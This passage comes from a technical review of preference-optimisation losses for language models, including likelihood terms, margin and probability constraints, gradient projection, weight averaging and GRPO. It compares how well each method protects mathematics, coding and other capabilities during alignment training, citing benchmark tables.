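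Convexity is the most doubtful of these for a neural network, because a network may not be able to represent the average of two reward functions that it can represent individually. This is probably why the result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who proved that a likelihood term gives no such guarantee for models that resemble real language models.

The bound is also very loose. It contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 5 and 60,000 pairs, the bound on the shortfall is at least 55, although no model can be more than 5 worse than another. The theorem gives a reason to add the term, but no useful estimate of how much it helps and no practical weight for it. In the proof, $\eta$ and $\beta$ both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so doubling the data would halve the weight of the SFT loss.

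A corollary extends the guarantee to new prompts if the training prompts cover them. To check coverage for two chat benchmarks, Liu and colleagues reduced each prompt's 1,536-number embedding to two numbers and found that the benchmark prompts fell in the same region as the training prompts. Two dimensions are too few to establish coverage, and the check did not include dedicated mathematics or programming benchmarks such as GSM8K.

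### A test on abilities outside the preference data

Liu and colleagues trained a Gemma-7B chat model on about 7,000 general preference pairs, with and without an SFT loss on the chosen answers. The loss was averaged per token and had a weight of 0.2. They measured mathematics and programming, which makes the experiment one of the more relevant tests of whether the loss protects capability. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks, and MBPP Plus checks the code with more tests.

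| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MBPP | MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45.4% | 75.0% | 45.8% | 50.3% | 44.2% |
| DPO | 45.3% | 75.7% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 49.9% | 79.1% | 49.8% | 54.2% | 46.3% |

The term raised the GSM8K score by 4.6 points over DPO and did no harm elsewhere. But plain DPO had lost almost nothing in this setting, so the gain looks more like additional learning from the chosen answers than protection of existing capability. A stronger test would repeat the comparison where DPO is known to do harm, such as in the Llama runs where GSM8K scores fell by nine points or more.

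The improvements in chat were small. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the term in 56% of comparisons for a Mistral-based model and 54% for the Gemma one, but each comparison used only 150 prompts, so either result could be due to chance. The chosen answers kept a notably higher probability during training, as intended.

### What developers report using

When Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO ($\beta=0.1$), it added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2. The term was meant to keep output in the desired format and to stop the chosen answers from losing probability, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a reply, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss would push their probability up and down at the same time.

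The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA combined DPO with a weighted SFT loss on the chosen answers. For prompts without a known correct answer, NVIDIA used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen answers, so that the SFT loss wouldn't teach the model to write poor ones. A later training stage replaced DPO with a loss whose target margin matches the difference in quality between the two answers. That stage kept the SFT loss, but with a weight of only 0.00001.

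Both reports date from 2024, and the weight given to training on the chosen answers has varied since then. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a model that grades other models' answers, trained from Llama 3.1 8B with the loss of Pang and colleagues. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. Chen and Yuille use 0.5 for agents. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, which experiments with image-reading models, uses 0.001 in one of its comparison methods.

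Other recent recipes tune different settings. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open family of multimodal models, compares learning rates, batch sizes and values of $\beta$ for ordinary DPO, a length-normalised version and online DPO. Those sweeps do not vary the weight of a likelihood term, though the loss could still include one with a fixed weight.

The reported weights range from 0.00001 to 1, but they aren't directly comparable. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.2 on the average log-probability per token is equivalent to a weight of 0.001 on the total log-probability. The effect of a given weight also depends on $\beta$, which sets the strength of the ranking loss. A developer who copies a weight from one codebase to another may change the balance between the two losses by a factor of several hundred.

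### When the chosen answers are worse than the model

The label "chosen" means only that an answer is better than the rejected one. If a strong model can already write something better than both, the ranking loss still provides useful information, but a likelihood term trains the model towards the weaker chosen answer.

When the Allen Institute for AI trained its open Olmo 3 models, further SFT on the chosen answers from its preference data for reasoning lowered the score on every task in the evaluation, while DPO on the same pairs improved the model (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The test used SFT alone, so adding a small likelihood term to DPO might have done little harm. But that term would have pushed the model toward the same answers that lowered its scores under SFT.

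Removing the term doesn't always remove the dependence on the quality of the chosen answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen answers, so their quality limits how good the model can become. This is because lowering the probability of a model's own random samples has almost no effect on average, so training mainly raises the probability of the chosen answers.

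Training a model to imitate the chosen answers can work well if those answers are better than the model's own. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2026) presents MMPO, which combines a likelihood objective with a ranking term. Najafi and Fyshe tested it on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, using pairs from UltraFeedback and another public dataset. MMPO preserved general ability, measured as average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, better than DPO and SimPO did, and its chat win rates were competitive or better.

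The published code for MMPO turns out to be SFT in another form. Its loss is

$$-\log\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big)-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

where each score is the answer's log-probability plus a number that doesn't change during training. Since $\sigma(s_w-s_l)=e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, the sum in the first part cancels against the denominator in the second, and the whole expression equals $-s_w$. With scores of −1 and −2, for example, the two parts are 0.687 and 0.313, which add up to 1. The rejected answer has no effect on the gradient.

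Najafi and Fyshe credit the results to implicit preference optimisation, but this loss contains none. The cancellation also explains why they found MMPO unusually stable when they changed $\beta$, because $\beta$ affects only the constant part of the scores. In effect, their experiment compares SFT on the chosen answers with DPO and SimPO, and it supports the view that raising the probability of good answers does less harm than lowering that of rejected ones. It doesn't cover mathematics problems that require a written solution, where the largest losses have occurred.

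### Text unlike the chosen answers

A likelihood term acts directly only on the chosen answers, so it protects other abilities to the extent that they depend on the same parameters in the same way. If the preference data consist of chat replies, the loss does not measure whether the model can still write a correct function or classify a question correctly.

Some of the experiments described earlier failed in this way. Yuan's model lost 30 points on a routing task even though a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5 kept the chosen answers about as probable as before. In the GSM8K-RANK runs, models broke down despite an SFT loss on human-written solutions, because the ranking loss was lowering the probability of solutions in a different style. To protect a wider range of abilities, the supervised data would have to include examples of them, or general text such as the pretraining data.

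### Choosing the weight

A higher weight on the likelihood term keeps the model closer to the chosen answers and reduces the influence of the ranking loss. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, the methods with a likelihood term preserved more of the Llama models' mathematical ability but improved chat less, although those methods also differed in other ways.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO plus an SFT loss on the chosen answers, varying only the weight of the SFT loss (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). (This group is separate from the RRHF team and the author of the routing experiment, though all three have a lead author named Yuan.) They stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the two losses were about equal at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at 0.693, so the SFT loss must have been about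 1.4 before weighting, which fits a per-token average but not a total over the answer.

The best weight for AlpacaEval 2 was 0.03. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the ordinary win rate unchanged at 21.9%. The term is very weak at this weight. For the two values of $\beta$ that Yuan and colleagues considered, its initial push on a 200-token answer is between 0.3% and 3% of DPO's.

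A larger change to the loss improved chat performance more. In many pairs, the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, so DPO's training signal starts to weaken before the model ranks the pair correctly. Yuan and colleagues ignore the reference model for these pairs, which raised the length-controlled win rate to 28.8% without any likelihood term.

The comparison covers chat win rates and how often the model ranks pairs correctly, but not mathematics or programming, so it doesn't show that 0.03 is the right weight for protecting capability. A developer who tunes the weight on chat alone may choose one too small to prevent losses in other areas. Pang and colleagues, who also applied the weight to a per-token average, tuned it on mathematics and settled on a value more than 30 times as large.

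In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, the effect of the SFT loss also depended on the task, so there may be no single best weight. A developer would need to run the chat and capability benchmarks at each candidate weight and choose the smallest one that keeps the drop in capability acceptable.

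## Can the change be bounded or constrained explicitly?

A likelihood term raises the probability of chosen answers but doesn't limit how far training can change the model. Other methods limit the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, the probabilities of those two answers, or the harm or capability loss that training may cause. Limiting the margin alone doesn't prevent damage. Methods that also fix the level of the probabilities have given better results, though few of the tests include mathematics or programming. The most direct evidence on capability comes from methods that restrict the direction of each update.

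### A finite target for the margin

DPO's target for the gap between the log-ratios rises steeply as labellers approach unanimity. At $\beta=0.1$, the target is 46 if 99% of them prefer the chosen answer and 92 if 99.99% do, so a difference of less than one percentage point doubles it.

IPO instead penalises the squared distance from a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$. According to Asadi and colleagues, Azar and colleagues designed it mainly to stop the KL penalty from vanishing, as it does in DPO when preferences look certain. Asadi and colleagues show that IPO in effect treats every label as uncertain, as though only 62% of labellers preferred the chosen answer. They think IPO's benefit comes from this uncertainty and that the squared distance isn't essential. DPO's loss also has a finite target when labels are uncertain. With an assumed 90% agreement among labellers, DPO's target gap is 22 at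 $\beta=0.1$, compared with 5 for IPO at $\tau=0.1$.

Setting a finite target for the gap between the chosen and rejected answers does not fix the probability of either one. In the earlier prompt with three possible answers, the chosen, rejected and unseen answers start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a target of 5, IPO's loss is zero whether they end at 0.797, 0.0032 and 0.2 or at 0.05, 0.0002 and 0.95. The loss therefore allows the chosen answer to become less likely, which is consistent with IPO's GSM8K score on Llama-3-Base, the lowest of the nine methods that Meng and colleagues compared.

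Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, adds a second target, for the rejected answer. The loss is

$$-Xe^{-X}-Ye^{-Y},\qquad X=\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l),\quad Y=-\alpha\rho_l$$

Each part is lowest when its variable equals 1. The gap between the log-ratios should therefore be $1/\beta$ and the rejected answer's log-ratio should be $-1/\alpha$, so the chosen answer's log-ratio should be $1/\beta-1/\alpha$. With both coefficients at 0.1, the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the chosen answer's doesn't change. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is still 0.1, the rejected answer's falls by 20 nats and the chosen answer's by 10, which makes the chosen answer 22,000 times less probable than before. The second target does fix the level of the log-ratios, but a poor choice of $\alpha$ sets that level to the wrong value.

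Tan also argues that this loss avoids the exploding gradients that DPO has when the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. But DPO's gradient explodes only when taken with respect to the raw probability. The gradient with respect to the log-probability never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude.

GPT-4 preferred Tan's models to DPO-trained ones in 56.5% of comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.7% for Llama-3-8B. Tan reports no capability benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the second target protects anything besides chat quality.

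### A second equation for two probabilities

Asadi and colleagues described DPO's weakness as one equation with two unknowns, and their method, C-3DPO, supplies a second equation. For some increasing function $\varphi$, it requires

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w))+\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l))=\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w))+\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$$

The right-hand side doesn't change during training, so the two probabilities can't both fall. Asadi and colleagues prove that if a model meets this condition and reaches the target margin, the chosen answer has gained probability and the rejected one has lost it.

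They try two functions for $\varphi$. The logarithm keeps the product of the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities constant, and the identity function keeps the sum constant. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen answer and 0.01 for the rejected one, and the target ratio is 20. Keeping the product constant gives probabilities of 0.063 and 0.0032. Keeping the sum constant gives 0.0286 and 0.0014, and the chosen answer's probability can never exceed 0.03.

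In practice, C-3DPO doesn't enforce the equation but adds a penalty for breaking it. For the product version, one form of the penalty is

$$\lambda\,(\rho_w+\rho_l)^2$$

with $\lambda=0.0002$ in the experiments. If both answers become ten times less probable, the penalty is only 0.004. In the printer example from *MaPPO*, where the two log-probabilities fell by 107 and 400, it would have been about 51, compared with a DPO loss of 0.69 at the start of training. The penalty therefore tolerates small drops and strongly opposes extreme ones.

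Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the product and sum versions against DPO, and the product version did better. It also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, DPO-Positive and two other methods designed to prevent falling probabilities. Its advantage over DPO was similar with the larger OLMo-13B-SFT. MT-Bench has some mathematics and coding questions, but GPT-4 grades the answers, and the experiments include no benchmark with exact answers.

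The experiments by Asadi and colleagues also suggest against applying such a constraint too strictly, because the best models had usually raised the probability of some unseen answers. Holding the labelled pair's total probability constant would also fix the total for all unseen answers, even if many of them are better than the chosen one.

### Treating all unseen answers as one

Guo and colleagues traced the free level in DPO to missing comparisons between labelled and unseen answers. Their method, proximalised preference optimisation (PRO, unrelated to the 2023 ranking method), restores these comparisons without generating any new answers. It combines all unseen answers into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled answers. The regulariser then compares every pair of answers, including pairs with the hyper response:

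$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(B(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,B(\sigma(\beta\rho_1-\beta\rho_2))\big)\Big]$$

$B(p)$ is a coin flip that lands heads with probability $p$. The divergence is zero when the two answers have equal log-ratios, and it grows as the log-ratios move apart. In one version of the method, adding this term has the same effect as running DPO with each labelled answer also marked as tied with everything the model might write instead.

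In the three-answer example, DPO's loss didn't change when both labelled answers became ten times less probable. With the hyper response included, each comparison between log-ratios of −2.30 and 1.53 adds a divergence of 0.018 at $\beta=0.1$ or 1.24 at $\beta=1$.

Guo and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the ratio of an answer's probability to its reference probability is highest for the chosen answer, lower for unseen answers, and lowest for the rejected answer. Since probabilities sum to one, the chosen answer must have become more probable. The proof requires a large enough $\alpha$ and a model that can represent any distribution.

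The hyper response constrains much less when answers are long. Any one answer of several hundred tokens is so improbable that the unseen answers together have a probability of almost one, both before and after training. The hyper response's log-ratio is therefore close to zero, and the regulariser mostly pulls each labelled answer back towards its reference probability. The regulariser also doesn't respond to a shift from good unseen answers to bad ones. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that nearly all unseen answers start with very low probabilities.

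To test the method, they trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback with several values of $\beta$ and reported each method's best results. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ARC | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.69 | 51.54 | 2.40 | 42.23 | 29.02 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 61.77 | 19.22 | 43.45 | 32.04 |
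| KTO | 17.39 | 55.38 | 25.69 | 41.00 | 33.04 |
| PRO, paired answers | 20.21 | 61.26 | 29.02 | 43.81 | 32.59 |

PRO's clearest advantage over DPO is on IFEval, where it scores almost ten points higher. But DPO improved on the SFT model in every column, so there was no capability loss for PRO to prevent. The SFT model's IFEval score of 2.40% is so low that some of the later gains may come from a change of format.

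Another experiment shows why it helps to have a constraint weight, $\alpha$, separate from $\beta$. Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the desirable answers from a dataset of individually labelled answers and trained Pythia-6.9B on the rest. The model's win rate was only 5.57%, and it often repeated meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ by a factor of ten or a hundred did not solve the problem. Raising $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.21%, higher than the 53.37% with the full dataset.

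### Conserving the probability of each pair

Im and colleagues add a penalty when the combined probability of the two labelled answers changes. They use the per-token probability $\bar\pi$, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, because whole-answer probabilities depend too strongly on length:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

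Suppose the chosen answer starts with a per-token probability of 0.6 and the rejected answer with 0.5, and the rejected answer then falls to 0.4. If the chosen answer rises to 0.7, the total stays at 1.1 and the penalty is zero. If the chosen answer falls to 0.5, the total drops by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04 before weighting. A likelihood term would keep pushing the chosen answer up in both cases, whereas this penalty also resists a rise in the total.

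The penalty anchors the level of the scores, but it doesn't conserve the pair's actual probability. If both answers have 100 tokens, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 per token makes the whole chosen answer about five million times more probable. The two answers' per-token figures in this example also add up to 1.1, so they can't be shares of one distribution.

Im and colleagues combined the penalty with length-normalised DPO (N-DPO) and with SimPO (N-SimPO). In the table, "chat" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "tests" is the average change in points across seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

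| Training | Mistral-7B: chat | Tests | Llama-3.1-8B: chat | Tests | OLMo-7B: chat | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18.2 | | 18.8 | | 4.5 | |
| DPO | 23.7 | −2.80 | 21.7 | −3.25 | 9.0 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | −0.98 | 25.0 | +3.04 | 9.9 | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.3 | −3.27 | 26.7 | +1.14 | 5.2 | −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 | −3.41 | 25.5 | +3.69 | 8.7 | −4.81 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | +3.88 | 4.1 | +0.53 | 2.7 | −4.89 |
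| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | +0.81 | 15.9 | +1.38 | 4.4 | +1.28 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures with all three models. The penalty was less reliable with SimPO. On OLMo, it improved chat but lowered the test average by another four points, with a 14-point drop on the easier ARC questions. Im and colleagues attribute this to SimPO's difficulties with OLMo, on which it worked best with the smallest updates they tried.

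The gains on the Llama tests may be partly due to format. Im and colleagues report an MMLU score of 43.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, while Kim and colleagues measured 68.8% for the same model. Plain DPO also raised the 43.3% score by almost five points, which is hard to explain as new knowledge.

The table is also not a fair test of the likelihood term. Llama's chat win rate fell from 18.8% to 4.1% with that term, far worse than in other experiments, which suggests that the settings were poorly chosen. The comparison between DPO and N-DPO is more useful, although N-DPO also changes how the loss treats length. Im and colleagues separated these two changes on AlpacaEval, where the penalty gave a further gain beyond that from normalising by length. None of the seven benchmarks requires a written solution.

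### A multiplier that adjusts itself

All these penalties have a fixed weight, whereas an explicit constraint sets how much change is allowed. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) formulate a constraint on capability in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, where the goal is to make a model as safe as possible while keeping its general performance within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the starting model's.

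In the multiplier method described earlier, $C$ is then the loss of capability, and training alternates between improving the model and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-\varepsilon)\big)$$

If the tolerance is 2 points, the measured loss is 5 points and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the multiplier rises by $0.1\times(5-2)=0.3$. The table continues this example with hypothetical measurements.

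| Measured loss | Change in the multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 points | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 points | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1 point | −0.10 | 0.45 |

The same update can limit the KL divergence from the reference model, with the multiplier serving as $\beta$. Benchmark scores are harder to use as $C$. Updating the multiplier requires only the score, but updating the model requires a gradient, and a count of correct answers has none. The developer has to substitute a smooth loss, such as the SFT loss on worked solutions, which may not follow the score closely. Scores are also noisy. At 80% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, larger than the tolerance in the example.

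A tolerance of 2 points on the average score would also have allowed Llama-3-Instruct's 19-point loss on GSM8K after DPO, because the model's average fell by only one point. Giving each benchmark its own constraint would avoid this. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses separate constraints for a different task, each with its own multiplier and step size.

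Two recent papers go further and constrain individual examples or the frequency of failures. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a constraint to each training example in supervised fine-tuning and learns how far to relax the constraints, which reduces the number of severe violations. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits how often fine-tuning may reduce a model's safety by more than a set amount. The same approach could limit how often a model fails questions it used to answer correctly.

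### Most constraints limit harm

The best-known methods with a multiplier also constrain safety, not capability. Safe RLHF (2024) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces reinforcement learning with DPO, but still needs both scoring models and relabels the preference data for each value of the multiplier.

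Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, remove the need for scoring models. They first train a model with ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels. Its log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, serve as the helpfulness reward $r$. For a given multiplier, the best constrained model is the one that would result from the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is harm. Solving for harm gives

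$$c(x,y)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\beta\rho^{\text{help}}(x,y)-\beta\rho(x,y)\big)+\text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

with $\rho^{\text{help}}$ for the log-ratio of the helpful model and $\rho$ for that of the new one. The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, as in DPO. The method can therefore train the new model directly on labels that show which of two answers is more harmful.

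For example, suppose one answer scores 1 higher than another on helpfulness but also 2 higher on harm. With $\lambda=0.25$, its combined reward is still higher by 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the safer answer's combined reward is higher by 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ the new model's log-ratio should be 10 higher for the safer answer than for the other.

Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far the final model falls short of the best one and on how much it violates the constraint. They report a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than most earlier methods. The objective still includes a KL penalty with a fixed $\beta$, but the adjustable multiplier responds only to harm, so it wouldn't change if the model lost the ability to do arithmetic.

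A limit on harm may do little to preserve capability. When Niu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Safe RLHF, its GSM8K score fell from 75.4% to 51.7%, and its score on the MATH competition problems fell from 27.6% to 13.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH score fell from 74.8% to 44.6%. Both models also complied with more harmful requests on most of the safety tests, so the training failed at its main goal too. Niu and colleagues ran Safe RLHF as a baseline for their own method, and Safe RLHF's developers might have obtained better results.

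### Removing part of the gradient

Gradient projection constrains capability without a multiplier. It identifies directions in parameter space that would affect general abilities and removes them from each update.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small samples of general data, such as 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness, and subtract from each safety gradient its component along those directions. If the capability loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the safety loss has the gradient (−3, 4), an ordinary step of size 0.1 changes the parameters by (0.3, −0.4), which raises the capability loss by about 0.3. Removing the component along the capability gradient turns the safety gradient into (0, 4), and the step no longer affects the capability loss to a first approximation. However, the safety loss falls more slowly,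 by about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

The method also removes overlap between the safety and capability gradients when that overlap would help. If the safety gradient were (3, 4), an ordinary step would improve both losses, but projection would still discard the first component. A constraint that allows capability to improve would keep that component.

The protection is only approximate, because the relevant directions change as the model does. With DPO, Sun and colleagues therefore recompute them every five steps. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 3.35% with this updating but 1.50% when they computed the directions only once, about the same as without projection. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as AdamW, can also reintroduce part of the direction that projection removed.

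The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on safety data. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and safer models score higher. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and weight averaging mixes the weights from before and after training.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56.59 | 67.28 | 71.07 | 1.90 |
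| DPO | 97.66 | 41.22 | 66.21 | 0.25 |
| DPO with general data mixed in | 57.28 | 64.51 | 71.36 | 2.59 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.35 | 58.99 | 69.64 | 0.62 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 73.22 | 63.36 | 70.36 | 1.27 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 85.89 | 63.77 | 71.57 | 3.05 |

Projection kept about 70% of the safety gain and prevented most of the 26-point loss on IFEval. Mixing in general data preserved the IFEval score equally well but barely improved safety. LoRA did much worse when Sun and colleagues ran SFT before DPO. The IFEval score fell to 16.82%, so training fewer parameters doesn't by itself limit the damage.

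Sun and colleagues report average gain as the mean percentage change over ten benchmarks, which heavily weights tests with low starting scores. SimpleQA's rise from 1.90 to 3.05 counts as a 61% improvement, although it is only 1.15 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new method's average gain was 6.4 percentage points higher than that of GPM, an older projection method, and SimpleQA accounts for all of that difference. The individual scores are more informative, but they have no error ranges, and the main results don't include written mathematics or programming.

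Projection mainly protects the abilities represented in the general data. With only a helpfulness direction, the SimpleQA score was 1.94%. Adding a truthfulness direction raised it to 3.17% but slightly lowered the IFEval score. A likelihood term has a similar limitation, but with projection the developer can add another small dataset without training the model to imitate it.

### Leaving a layer's outputs unchanged

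Each layer of the network multiplies its input $k$ by a weight matrix $W$, so adding $\Delta$ to $W$ leaves the output for $k$ unchanged if $\Delta k=0$. Niu and colleagues use this fact in null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO). Their method collects the layer inputs that arise from 1,000 examples of general text, mathematics and code, then restricts updates to directions that leave the outputs for these inputs almost unchanged.

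Varied text uses nearly every direction to some extent, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as free when the general examples use it only weakly. A larger sample of these examples leaves fewer free directions, and in their tests it preserved more capability but improved safety less.

NSPO uses reinforcement learning to make models safer. The table compares it with DPO on safety labels and with BFPO, an earlier method that also trains on general data. The HarmBench score is the share of harmful requests that succeed, so lower is better. All results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

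| Training | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75.44 | 27.55 | 13.37 | 63.79 | 7.50 |
| DPO on safety labels | 62.55 | 22.85 | 10.71 | 57.78 | 5.67 |
| BFPO | 78.32 | 28.10 | 13.13 | 63.98 | 4.16 |
| NSPO | 76.42 | 27.10 | 13.43 | 63.64 | 0.18 |

DPO lost 13 points on GSM8K, while NSPO lost none and improved safety far more. This is strong evidence that safety training needn't reduce mathematical or programming ability. It is weaker evidence that projection is generally better than preference losses, because NSPO, unlike DPO, also learns from the model's own answers and a separate safety classifier. NSPO's stable MATH score is more convincing than its GSM8K score, because the mathematics examples used to build the projection came from GSM8K, which makes that benchmark an easy test.

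In a closer comparison, Niu and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning and changed only the constraint. Without any constraint, the model became much safer but lost considerable capability. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 prevented most of that loss but also much of the safety gain. NSPO improved safety and preserved capability, and each training step took 85 seconds instead of 108 because NSPO didn't need to run the reference model. The comparison included only one KL coefficient, so a smaller one might have given a better balance.

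NSPO also moved the parameters further than either of the other two runs, so the size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it does. This is evidence against any constraint that measures only distance.

Neither projection method enforces a tolerance such as 2 points. Niu and colleagues include one in their problem statement, but their algorithm has no multiplier and never measures benchmark performance during training. A developer using either method still has to test the finished model.

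### Averaging the weights after training

Weight averaging adds no term to the loss and leaves training unchanged. Afterwards, the developer mixes the old and the new parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+w\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

A weight $w$ of 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the trained one. Zhu and colleagues use a similar method that mixes the two models' logits, but the method here produces a single model that takes no extra compute to run.

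The experiments by Sun and colleagues allow a comparison with projection. For each run, the table shows how much of the StrongReject gain and the IFEval loss remained, relative to the same training without either method. A good method keeps much of the gain and little of the loss. The table omits Qwen's run with DPO alone, which had lowered IFEval by only one point.

| Training run | Averaging: safety gain kept | Averaging: IFEval loss left | Projection: safety gain kept | Projection: IFEval loss left |
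|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 51% | 33% | 94% | 69% |
| Llama, DPO | 40% | 15% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 62% | 22% | 88% | 40% |
| Qwen, SFT | 48% | 37% | 93% | 18% |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 56% | 31% | 103% | 3% |

Averaging always removed a larger share of the capability loss than of the safety gain, so it does more than partly undo the training. Projection was better on both measures for Qwen. For Llama, projection kept more of the safety gain, but averaging left a smaller IFEval loss in two of the three runs.

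These results come from one mixture per run. A different $w$ might have given a better balance, and a fair comparison would choose $w$ so that both methods were equally safe. Sun and colleagues also didn't compare averaging with a likelihood term or an adjusted KL penalty.

Averaging makes it easy to limit measured capability loss. A developer can create several mixtures from one training run, test each on separate benchmarks and choose the largest $w$ that keeps the capability loss on every benchmark within the tolerance. Testing another value of $w$ requires an evaluation but no retraining, and the benchmark scores don't have to be differentiable.

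## Is a constraint still needed when a model learns from its own answers?

On-policy training scores the answers the model currently writes, so it can correct some of the drift that offline losses miss. Since 2025, several developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason, because a program can check the answers. The case for a constraint is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model, because training can exploit that model's mistakes. Neither kind of reward protects abilities that the training prompts don't exercise.

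### What sampling changes

In the earlier example of a prompt with three possible answers, DPO's loss fell while the probability of the unseen answer rose to 95%. During on-policy training, a model in that state would write the unseen answer about 19 times in 20. If the answer is bad, it receives a low reward and training makes it less probable.

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

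$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the others. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of PPO's value model.

This correction works only if the model still occasionally writes a better answer. If the good answer has a probability of 5%, a group of 16 answers will not include it 44% of the time. All the rewards are then equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

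PPO and GRPO also clip each update. Once a token in a good answer has become, say, 1.2 times as probable as when the model sampled it, the objective no longer rewards raising its probability further. This limits the change in each round but not the total change over many rounds. After ten rounds at the limit, a token that started at 10% could reach 62%.

### Estimating the divergence

Because on-policy training produces samples from the current model, developers can estimate the KL divergence as they train, and they have several ways to do it. *InstructGPT* used the simplest estimate, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each sampled token. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 model that introduced GRPO, used an estimate called K3:

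$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1$$

If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, the log-ratio is 1.61 and K3 is 0.81. If it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the log-ratio is −1.61 and K3 is 2.39. K3 is never negative, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why its average still equals the true divergence when the answers come from the current model.

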